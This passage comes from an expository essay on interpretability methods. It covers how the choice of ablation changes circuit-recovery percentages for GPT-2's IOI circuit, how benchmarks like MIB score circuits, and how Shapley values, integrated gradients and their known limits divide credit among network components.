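Some automatic methods ablate components one after another and permanently discard any whose loss does no harm. If such a search tests A3 before A4, it discards A3, because A4 still works, and then has to keep A4. If it tests A4 first, it keeps A3 instead. The circuit of A1, A2 and A4 recovers 100 percent of the score, but ablating it loses only 50 percent, because A3 still works. If we look for the smallest set whose removal destroys the behavior, we might choose A1, A3 and A4. Ablating these loses 100 percent of the score, but they recover only 50 percent by themselves.

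Chen and colleagues therefore searched GPT-2 small in both directions at once, on the IOI task and two others. They compared the resulting circuits with same-sized circuits from searches that only damaged the model. Removing the new circuits hurt the model's performance more, and repeated searches produced more similar circuits. Yet both kinds of circuit recovered the behavior about equally well, so measuring only the share recovered would not have been enough to find what the usual searches had missed.

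Even two tests of recovery can disagree. Miller and colleagues point out that pasting a circuit's normal outputs into a corrupted run lets the restored information travel through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a normal run prevents this.

### The 87 percent under other tests

Wang and colleagues got the 87 percent figure in 2022 with one combination of these choices. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and they distinguished between token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other combinations, some scores were above 100 percent and others were below 0.

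Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores were also lower when the test didn't distinguish between token positions. The score rose with the number of prompts Miller and colleagues averaged over.

Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so Miller and colleagues argue that the test should also remove connections at particular positions. The median score in that test was well over 100 percent, so matching the test to the description doesn't reproduce the 87 percent figure.

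The percentage also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so the circuit recovers 100 percent if we average first, as Wang and colleagues did. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 200 and 80, which average 140. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher results on the real prompts.

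A prompt on which the full model barely prefers the right name can dominate an average of per-prompt percentages. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit "recovers" 30,000 percent, and Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands. Averaging the logit differences before computing the percentage is safer, but it hides how much the prompts differ. Even the middle half of the scores, which leaves out the extremes, spanned up to 50 percentage points.

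The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") than on prompts that mention it second ("Mary and John ... John"). The overall percentage therefore depends on how many of each the researchers include.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One of them helps a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as we would expect from guessing. When they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because the replacements pointed to the other sport. The baseline v(∅) is thus 33 percent under one ablation and 0 under the other, before anyone has tested a circuit. (The researchers who described this circuit wanted to find where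 the model recalls the fact, and didn't claim to have found everything it needs.)

### A transformer whose program is known

We don't know a trained network's true circuit well enough to tell whether one of these tests is right, so Miller and colleagues turned to a tiny transformer whose workings are completely known. A tool called Tracr had compiled it by translating a short program directly into the model's weights, with no training.

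At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One attention head in the second layer reads directly from the input, but it uses this connection only for position information, which is the same for every input.

If we replace the signal on this connection with zeros, the head no longer receives the positions, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If we instead use the signal from another input, the head receives the same positions as before. Nothing changes, so the connection doesn't count.

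This choice had already affected how researchers judged their methods. An earlier study tested three automatic methods on this model and another compiled one, and none fully recovered the "true" circuit. But the study defined the true circuit by zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did, and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

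The whole program is already known, so learning more about the model cannot settle whether the connection is part of the circuit. To settle that, we have to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. The same issue arose with head 0.11 in GPT-2 small, which received credit on every IOI prompt whether or not a name was repeated.

### Prompts, populations and alternatives

These percentages depend on the prompts, much as heritability depends on the population. The IOI circuit's score changes with the mix of prompts even if the model and the circuit stay the same, just as g's share changed with the average of e in the g × e example.

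The comparison with genetics fails for the replacement value. A geneticist who studies a human population has to take its genotypes and environments as they are, but an experimenter chooses the ablation and may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. This freedom makes it easy to pick, even unintentionally, a test that makes the circuit look better than it is. It also lets researchers test the same network under every condition they care about and report how the result changes, which Lewontin thought impossible for complex human traits.

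One can reply that the choice of ablation is part of the question. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the IOI circuit should include whatever determines that the next word should be a name, and averages if we take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the name. On this view, 87 percent isn't arbitrary, but it measures something narrower than how much of the behavior the circuit explains.

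That is a good reply when the purpose determines the alternative, as when we want to know how the model distinguishes two landmarks. It is less convincing for zeros, because some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state that zeros create. No purpose determines how many prompts to average, but researchers can at least add prompts until the score stops changing.

Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. Gong and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement, and their score for finding the known backup heads stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Ranking the heads by single ablations scored between 0.603 and 0.753. These findings are mostly about how components rank, and a ranking can stay the same while every percentage changes.

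### Fixing the test in a benchmark

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues removes much of the freedom in choosing a method by fixing the details in advance. It pairs each prompt with an altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. The score is the difference between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers.

Mueller and colleagues also observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, while others want a circuit that behaves like the model, including where the model does badly. MIB has a measure for each. Let f(k) be the share recovered by the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the model's connections. Then

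CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) and a low CMD (circuit-model distance) are good. A circuit that recovers 120 percent improves the CPR but adds an error of 20 percent to the CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition that used the same two measures.

Averaging over circuit sizes also prevents anyone from picking the size that makes a method look best. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a flaw in the CMD. A method that correctly finds components with a strong negative effect will include them early, which lowers f and makes the method look worse.

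MIB's results also show how much the fixed test matters. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one search method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the altered prompts for its own ablations, but 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the final test also uses the altered prompts. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, the same method was slightly better at picking out the right connections with averages (0.78) than with altered prompts (0.73). That difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that the altered prompts' large advantage on the IOI task came partly from matching the test.

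A benchmark makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that its conventions are the right ones. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the altered prompt and the metric help define the task. The two measures are meant for comparing search methods, and neither gives the percentage of a behavior that a particular circuit explains.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to derive the replacement value from a principle. They ask how well the model could possibly do without any information from the component. Their answer is to replace the component's output with the constant a that minimizes the average of

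L(model's prediction with a, intact model's prediction),

where L measures how far apart the two predictions are and the average runs over the prompts for the task.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that other ablation methods mix two effects: deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later components, for instance by making the prompt look like a different one. Only deletion measures the component's contribution, so the paper aims to minimize spoofing.

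No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less expected damage than the best constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the values it might take. Each of those values, used as a constant, does at least as much damage as the best constant, so the average must too. This covers zeros, averages and outputs from randomly chosen prompts. It doesn't cover outputs from an altered prompt that shares most of its words with the original, because they may still carry useful information.

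On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. The choice of ablation also changed how the 2022 circuit compared with alternatives. Under the other ablations, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections that deviated 84 to 85 percent less from the model's predictions than the 2022 circuit did. The best circuit of the same size deviated only 29 percent less under optimal ablation.

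This is the most principled choice of a constant so far, but researchers still have to choose the prompts and L, and the best constant depends on both. It also depends on which other components are ablated, so Li and Janson have to find new constants for each circuit. If researchers filled in a table of v(S) this way, the same head could have a different constant in every row. Each entry would still measure the best the model can do with only S working, but an interaction calculated from the entries would partly reflect the changing constants.

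A high score alone is not a reason to prefer an ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get by patching in values from other prompts than by using averages. But the circuits from patching were unsatisfying, so the researchers chose averages, which gave more complete circuits.

### Measuring how much the choices matter

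Researchers can also vary these choices and measure the effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a common fast approximation, it was often larger than the average.

They then repeated whole searches on random resamples of the same prompts, in three models and on three tasks. On average, two circuits shared 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either one.

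Changing the method could have a larger effect. Two searches of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model looked for a circuit that completes a span of years with a later year. One used averages and summed each connection's scores, while the other used values from altered prompts and took the median score. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections, and the reported overlap implies that they shared only 3. Both differed from the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so that percentage could not distinguish them.

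Some of this instability may be harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The circuits seem to differ in which interchangeable connections they include, as in the example with A3 and A4. This is a reason to trust the circuits' account of the mechanism as a whole, but not the percentage for any single connection.

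Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating each search on at least 100 resamples of the data and reporting how much the circuits overlap, with 80 percent as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also suggest varying the intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes such a test, which measures the effect of a fixed set of heads by removal and by patching in two directions.

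## How Shapley values divide credit among components

Once researchers have chosen the components, prompts, score and replacement values, the value function v(S) is a fixed table, but interactions still keep the components' shares from adding up to 100 percent. The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing credit so that the shares always add up to 100 percent. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which what players earn depends on who works together.

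In such a game, v(S) is the amount the group of players S can earn without the others. A table of ablation results has the same form, with components as the players and the measured behavior as the earnings.

### Averaging over every order

Start with every component ablated and switch the components on one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in the score when it comes on. The credits must add up to v(N) − v(∅), because the score starts at v(∅) and ends at v(N). A component's credit usually depends on what was already working, however, so its Shapley value is the average of its credits over all n! possible orders:

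φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(components before i, and i) − v(components before i)],

where the sum runs over the orders.

Many orders have the same set S of components before i. Those components can come in |S|! different orders, and the ones after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. We can therefore also write the average as a sum over all sets S that don't contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

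Two components, A and B, have only two orders, so

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(B)].

The first bracket is the amount A recovers alone, and the second is the amount lost by ablating only A. With two players, the Shapley share is therefore the average of the share recovered and the share lost. In the invented table in the opening section, the circuit's shares were 70 and 25 percent, which average 47.5 percent. The remainder's were 75 and 30 percent, which average 52.5 percent, so the two Shapley shares now add up to 100 percent.

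For the two idealized cases of interacting heads, the credits are:

| | Both needed: A | Both needed: B | Either suffices: A | Either suffices: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comes on first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B comes on first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each head gets 50 percent in both cases, although one head alone recovered 0 percent when the model needed both heads and 100 percent when either sufficed. If the effects add, a head gets the same credit in both orders, so averaging changes nothing.

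Unequal shares can also come out of interactions. Suppose a model needs one previous-token head, P, and at least one of two induction heads, I₁ and I₂. The behavior appears all at once, when the second necessary part comes on:

| Order | Head that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| P, I₁, I₂ | I₁ |
| P, I₂, I₁ | I₂ |
| I₁, P, I₂ | P |
| I₂, P, I₁ | P |
| I₁, I₂, P | P |
| I₂, I₁, P | P |

P gets two thirds of the credit and each induction head gets a sixth. Ablating one component at a time would give P all the credit and the induction heads none. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) describes a game with the same structure, in which three players divide 300 and receive 200, 50 and 50.

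### Why the axioms leave only one rule

One could object that the average over orders is just one more convention, since nobody really switches a network's heads on in a random order. Shapley's answer was a theorem. The average is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, for every possible table:

- The shares add up to the total, v(N) − v(∅).
- Two components get equal shares if swapping them would never change the score.
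- A component gets nothing if switching it on never changes the score.
- If the score is a sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares for the two.

(Narahari combines the conditions about the total and about irrelevant players into one, so his version has three.)

The last condition, additivity, is the least obvious. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of several hospitals that use the same medical model but can't share their test data. Each hospital can calculate the components' shares for its own patients, and additivity lets researchers combine the results to get the shares for all the patients together. For a language model, additivity means that when a measure of its behavior is averaged over prompts, each component's share is the average of its shares for the individual prompts.

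To see why these conditions allow only one division of credit, suppose a behavior of size c appears only when all the components in some set D work. Components outside D never matter, so they get nothing. The components in D are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. The shares must add up to c, so each component in D gets c divided by the number of components in D.

Narahari proves that, if we measure all scores from v(∅), there is exactly one way to build any table by adding up such all-or-nothing behaviors, one for each set D. The amounts can be negative. By additivity, we can then divide each amount equally among the members of its set D and add up each component's shares.

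When either head suffices, we can write the behavior as the sum of a behavior of size 1 that requires only A, another of size 1 that requires only B, and one of size −1 that requires both. One head alone gives 1, and both together give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A gets all of its own 1 and half of the −1, for a total of 0.5.

That −1 is the interaction between the heads. In general, a component's Shapley value is its effect when it works alone, plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

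Additivity also resolves the example of A1, A2, A3 and A4 in the previous section, where damaging and restoring single components each detected only half of the mechanism. The Shapley value divides each of the model's two points equally between the two components responsible for it, so all four get 25 percent of the credit.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation*, a 2019 paper about crediting a model's inputs, describes the uniqueness theorem as a strong argument for the rule, but includes the caveat that the shares still depend on how researchers set up the game.

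### Name movers and backups as two players

In Gong and colleagues' measurements on the IOI task, ablating the three name movers cost 0.28 of the logit difference, and ablating all eleven heads cost 1.30. We can treat the name movers as one player and the eight backups as the other, with the rest of the model working throughout. If ablating only the backups costs x, the name movers get

(0.28 + 1.30 − x) / 2.

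Gong and colleagues measured x as 0.30. The name movers therefore get 0.64 and the backups 0.66, or 49 and 51 percent of the 1.30.

Without averaging, whichever group we ablated second would seem more than three times as important as the other, because it would cost about 1.00 and the first only about 0.30. (It makes no difference to the average whether we switch components on or off, because every order of switching on is some order of switching off in reverse.)

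The Shapley values also add up to the whole loss of 1.30, while the eleven heads' single losses added up to only about half of it. The Shapley values don't divide the rest of the intact margin, because the other 133 heads were working in every measurement.

In the intact model, the name movers' direct contribution toward the right name was more than four times the backups', so a nearly even split of credit does not mean that the two groups' direct contributions are equal.

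Although Shapley shares always total 100 percent, a single share can be above 100 or below 0. In an invented example, a core adds 4 to the verdict score and a counterweight cancels a quarter of that, so together they raise the score by 3. The core adds 4 if it comes on first and 3 if it comes on second, so its share is the average, 3.5, or 117 percent. The counterweight adds 0 if it comes on first and −1 if it comes on second, so its share is −0.5, or −17 percent, which seems right for a component that works against the answer.

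### Genes, worms and brain lesions

Biologists and neuroscientists used Shapley values this way before researchers applied them to large neural networks. They often learn what a gene or brain region does by disabling it, but backups can hide its role, as they can in neural networks. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) points out that disabling one element at a time often has little effect, partly because of duplicate genes and alternative pathways.

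*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan et al., 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Experimenters disable many combinations of elements, measure how well the system performs each time, and calculate each element's Shapley value from the results. Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

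Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of working and disabled genes, and used a statistical model to predict the rest. They also summarized the results in a simplified formula. If each gene's name stands for 1 when the gene works and 0 when it doesn't, then survival is approximately

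RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1).

Every term is an all-or-nothing behavior, so we can find the Shapley values by dividing each term equally among its genes. *RAD18*, for example, gets half of each of its two-gene terms (0.26, 0.17 and 0.12) and a third of each of its three-gene terms (0.20, 0.15 and 0.10).

| Gene | Share recovered alone | Share lost without it | Shapley share |
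|---|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* | 0% | 100% | 42.5% |
| *REV3* | 0% | 61% | 24.7% |
| *RAD24* | 0% | 47% | 18.5% |
| *ELG1* | 0% | 37% | 14.3% |
| Total | 0% | 245% | 100% |

(The fifth gene, *CTF18*, had a share of 4 percent in the full analysis, but the simplified formula leaves out its many small effects.)

Kaufman and colleagues also analyzed data from earlier experiments on the worm *C. elegans*, in which researchers destroyed various combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and observed how well the worms found their way to certain chemicals. One pair, ASE, got the most credit for all four chemicals in the analysis. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms would do better without it. This agrees with later experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxic chemicals.

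The worm data covered only 31 of the 256 combinations, so the statistical model predicted the other 225. Kaufman and colleagues argue that a Shapley value is more accurate than the individual predictions behind it, because errors tend to cancel in the average. This argument holds if the predictions are unbiased. When the researchers left out measured combinations one at a time, the model predicted 65 to 80 percent of the variance, but this test doesn't measure how well it would do on combinations very different from those 31.

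Researchers still use the method. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applied it to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) used it to relate patients' movement problems to damage in 150 brain areas, with an extra player representing the rest of the brain.

### Sampling instead of measuring every subset

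An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ entries in the table of v(S). That is four measurements if we treat the name movers and backups as two groups, but dividing the same 1.30 among the eleven individual heads would take 2,048.

The image-recognition network Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, which detect patterns across an image. The number of entries in its table would be more than 5,000 digits long. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the filters' Shapley values, using accuracy as the score and each filter's average output as its replacement value.

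The Shapley value is an average over orders, so we can estimate it from a random sample of them. Each sampled order gives one credit value for every component. The estimate is unbiased, but a precise one can require many orders. Suppose any one of 100 interchangeable heads is enough for a behavior. In each order only the first head gets credit, so each head's true share is 1 percent. After 1,000 random orders, which can require about 100,000 measurements, the typical error is still 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the share.

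Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts. They removed filters from the full network in a random order, and once accuracy fell below a threshold, they assumed the remaining filters would add nothing. This assumption makes sense for accuracy, which is close to zero in a badly damaged network. It would be riskier for a logit difference, which can keep changing after the wrong answer's logit exceeds the right answer's.

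Their other shortcut was adaptive sampling. They wanted to find the 100 most important filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside that group. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the estimates from adaptive sampling had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is strong evidence that the method can find a few critical filters among thousands. The removals don't test the size of each filter's share, because the 36-point drop was measured with all the other filters working and needn't equal the sum of the ten Shapley values.

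Ghorbani and Zou also used other scores. They studied a network that guesses gender from photographs of faces and makes more errors on Black women, and calculated which filters contributed most to the disparity. Removing those few filters reduced the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy.

*Mechanist* (2026), a paper on using AI to study intelligence, recommends reporting the approximation error and the amount of computation used alongside Shapley-based results for a model's inputs. The same advice makes sense for components, because anyone who uses an estimate should know how precise it is.

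### Query, key and value

Shapley values don't require sampling when there are few enough players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides the credit within a single attention head among its query and key, which together set the attention weights, and its value.

Each of the three can come from the original prompt or from an altered one, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. For each combination, Saurez and colleagues measure how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. If s(QK) is the result when the query and key come from the original prompt and the value from the altered one, and so on for the others, the query's Shapley value is

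φ(Q) = ⅓ [s(Q) − s(∅)] + ⅙ [s(QK) − s(K)] + ⅙ [s(QV) − s(V)] + ⅓ [s(QKV) − s(KV)].

The query comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, equally often after the key and after the value, so those two terms each have a weight of a sixth.

The three Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the head's results on the original and altered prompts. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, most of the name movers' credit goes to the query, and most of the S-inhibition heads' credit goes to the key. The result for the name movers fits the 2022 circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries.

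UNPACK's fixed split into thirds matches the Shapley division if the head contributes nothing unless all three carry the relevant information. Researchers can use the eight measurements to check whether a particular head meets this condition.

Saurez and colleagues then divide each part's credit among the earlier components that supplied it. For simplicity, they consider only the last token position and ignore the effect of normalization. The credit they trace back through the whole model is therefore approximate, although the division within a head is exact for the score they chose.

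### Integrated gradients

Another way to avoid 2ⁿ measurements is to turn all the components up together. A gradient measures how much the score would change if we changed a component's output slightly. Calculating the gradients for all components at once takes little compute, but gradients can miss redundancy. Suppose the score is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are the outputs of two heads and both are normally 1. The sum is 2, so a slight change in either output doesn't affect the score, and both gradients are zero.

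Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual values. They designed the method for a model's inputs, but others have since applied it to components. If x′ is the baseline and x the actual values, component i gets

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα,

where F is the score and α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few steps.

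In the example with redundant heads, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The score rises until both reach 0.5, and after that the gradients are zero. Each head therefore gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that their method corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule from economics. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter individually. If each component's output is divided into thousands of small portions that are switched on in a random order, roughly the same fraction of every component will be on at any moment, so nearly every order stays close to the straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the credit averaged over such orders approaches the credit given by the Aumann–Shapley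 rule as the portions shrink.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on products. In the earlier attention example, both give 2.4 of the total 4.4 to the weight and 2.0 to the value. They can disagree about a neuron with a threshold. Suppose the neuron outputs a + b − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that a rises from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2. The final output is 1, and neither input produces anything alone, so their Shapley values are 0.5 each. Along the straight line between the starting and final inputs, the output starts to rise when both inputs are two thirds of the way up. From there b rises twice as fast as a, so integrated gradients give two thirds of the credit to b and one third to a. The results differ because Shapley values use only the outputs with each input fully on or fully off, while integrated gradients also depend on how the neuron responds to the inputs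 in between.

Researchers now often use integrated gradients to search for circuits, and *Mechanist* lists among the standard tools a version that scores connections between components. But a method that uses the formula does not necessarily give credit to redundant components. Gong and colleagues tested whether a version for attention heads could find the eight IOI backups. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.581, slightly worse than ranking the heads by single ablations. This version scales up one attention layer at a time while the rest of the model runs normally. So when it scores a backup in layer 11, the name movers in layers 9 and 10 are fully on, and the calculation never includes the states in which the backup matters most.

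## What Shapley values leave unsettled

Two interacting heads each get a Shapley share of 50 percent, whether the model needs both or either one is enough. But ablating one head destroys the behavior if the model needs both and changes nothing if either is enough, so we can't predict the effect of an ablation from the shares.

The Shapley values of two heads don't determine how much of a behavior is lost when one of them is ablated. Suppose the whole behavior has size 1 and either head alone produces k. A head is credited with k if it is added first and 1 − k if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is ½ for every value of k. Ablating it removes 1 − k, which could be 5 percent of the behavior or 95 percent.

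Even a share of zero doesn't mean a component is safe to remove. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that improve a network's performance when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. They use the example to show that the Shapley formula takes interactions into account. But suppose the score is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Each neuron then lowers the score by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added second. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each neuron gets zero, although removing either one from the intact model would lower the score from 1 to 0.

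*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials that mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results for overall survival.

A defender can reply that a Shapley value is a component's average effect over many backgrounds, not a forecast of one particular ablation. That average is useful when we don't know which other components will be working. Shapley values can also be very good at finding important components, as they were for the few critical filters in Ghorbani and Zou's image-recognition network.

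I think this reply succeeds for rankings, at least in networks where a few parts are critical and have no backups. Language models often have many heads that researchers can remove with little loss, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports in a review of ablation studies. Some of those heads may simply do nothing, but where they back one another up, no single number per head can say which sets are safe to remove. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested this on attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, which models interactions between heads, let them prune more heads than a method that gives each head one additive score. (The additive scores came from a linear regression, not from Shapley values.)

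### An impossibility theorem about inputs

Most criticism of Shapley values in machine learning concerns their use on a model's inputs, or features, rather than on its internal components. SHAP, the best-known software for applying them to features, divides a prediction among those features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how the result can mislead. A person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and x gets a Shapley value of +2. This person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in x would lower it.

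Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

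The theorem's proof constructs a model with any chosen response to small changes in a feature and any chosen score for that feature. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's output far from the input in question. We can change the output there to produce any score without affecting how the model responds near the input.

So if we know only the scores, and the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no test of whether raising a feature would raise the output is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A test that detects this effect at least 80 percent of the time in every model that has it must also report it at least 80 percent of the time in some models that don't.

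This is a worst-case result and might not hold for real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did poorly on images.

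The theorem requires features that can take many values, so it applies to components if we treat their activations as adjustable quantities, as Ahmad and colleagues did when they varied a neuron's signal by degrees. It doesn't apply as stated to components that are either working or ablated. For those, the example with k supports a similar conclusion, since a share of ½ is compatible with any loss from 0 to 100 percent.

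The theorem also limits only what we can infer from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead. For inputs, this can require many evaluations, such as the roughly 20,000 they need to detect small effects reliably in one example with ten features. Testing components is much easier. We can find the effect of ablating one head from the intact model by comparing two entries in the table of v(S), so we don't need to infer it from a Shapley value.

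*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both stable and faithful. This is because equally good models can rely on those features to different degrees. The theorem applies less well to circuit studies, since a study usually concerns one trained network and its ranking doesn't have to hold for others.

### How many parts to count

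Shapley shares also depend on how we divide the network into components. Suppose a behavior needs both A and B, so A gets ½. Now suppose B has two parts, B₁ and B₂, and we count them as separate components. The behavior still appears all at once, when we turn on the last necessary part. The table shows which part gets the credit in each order, depending on how B works inside.

| Order | B needs both of its parts | B needs only one of its parts |
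|---|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂ | B₂ | B₁ |
| A, B₂, B₁ | B₁ | B₂ |
| B₁, A, B₂ | B₂ | A |
| B₂, A, B₁ | B₁ | A |
| B₁, B₂, A | A | A |
| B₂, B₁, A | A | A |
| Share of A | 2/6 = 1/3 | 4/6 = 2/3 |

A's share has changed from ½ to ⅓ or ⅔, although neither A nor the network behaves differently. Splitting B into more parts makes the change larger. If B is an attention head with 64 channels and the behavior requires them all, A gets 1/65, or 1.5 percent. If any one channel is enough, A gets 64/65, or 98.5 percent.

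Kumar and colleagues found the same effect with inputs. They add a feature C that is always equal to B, and A's share changes from

½ (effect of A alone) + ½ (effect of A after B)

to

⅓ (effect of A alone) + ⅔ (effect of A after B).

Suppose a model outputs 1 only when it has the information in both A and B. A has no effect alone and an effect of 1 after B, so its share is ½. Adding a copy of B as a separate feature raises A's share to ⅔, because A is now more likely to come after either B or its copy. Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors checking effectively the same model for fairness could therefore get different figures, depending on whether they count a stand-in for a sensitive trait as a separate feature.

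Saurez and colleagues choose to treat an attention head's query, key and value as three separate players when they divide its credit. If the head needs all three, the value gets a third of the credit. If we counted the query and key as one player, because they set the attention weights together, the value would get half.

One remedy is to fix some groups in advance, as in a rule the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. The rule averages only over orders in which the members of each group come on one after another. Grouping B₁ and B₂ excludes the third and fourth orders in the table. A then gets the credit in two of the remaining four orders, however B works internally, so A's share stays at ½.

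The choice of groups still affects how credit is shared. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers the product x₁x₂x₃, with each factor going from 0 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each factor ⅓. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, sharing the credit layer by layer gives ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the ½. The paper objects that these layer-by-layer shares depend on how the network is arranged and not only on the function it computes.

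That objection is serious when we want to explain a function of the inputs, but less so for circuits, because researchers want to understand the arrangement itself. But there are several sensible ways to group a transformer's parts. Grouping heads by layer puts head 10.0, a name mover, with head 10.6, one of its backups, while grouping by function separates them. Owen's rule works well when the question already determines the groups, such as when we ask how much credit the name movers deserve relative to the backups.

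### States the network never enters

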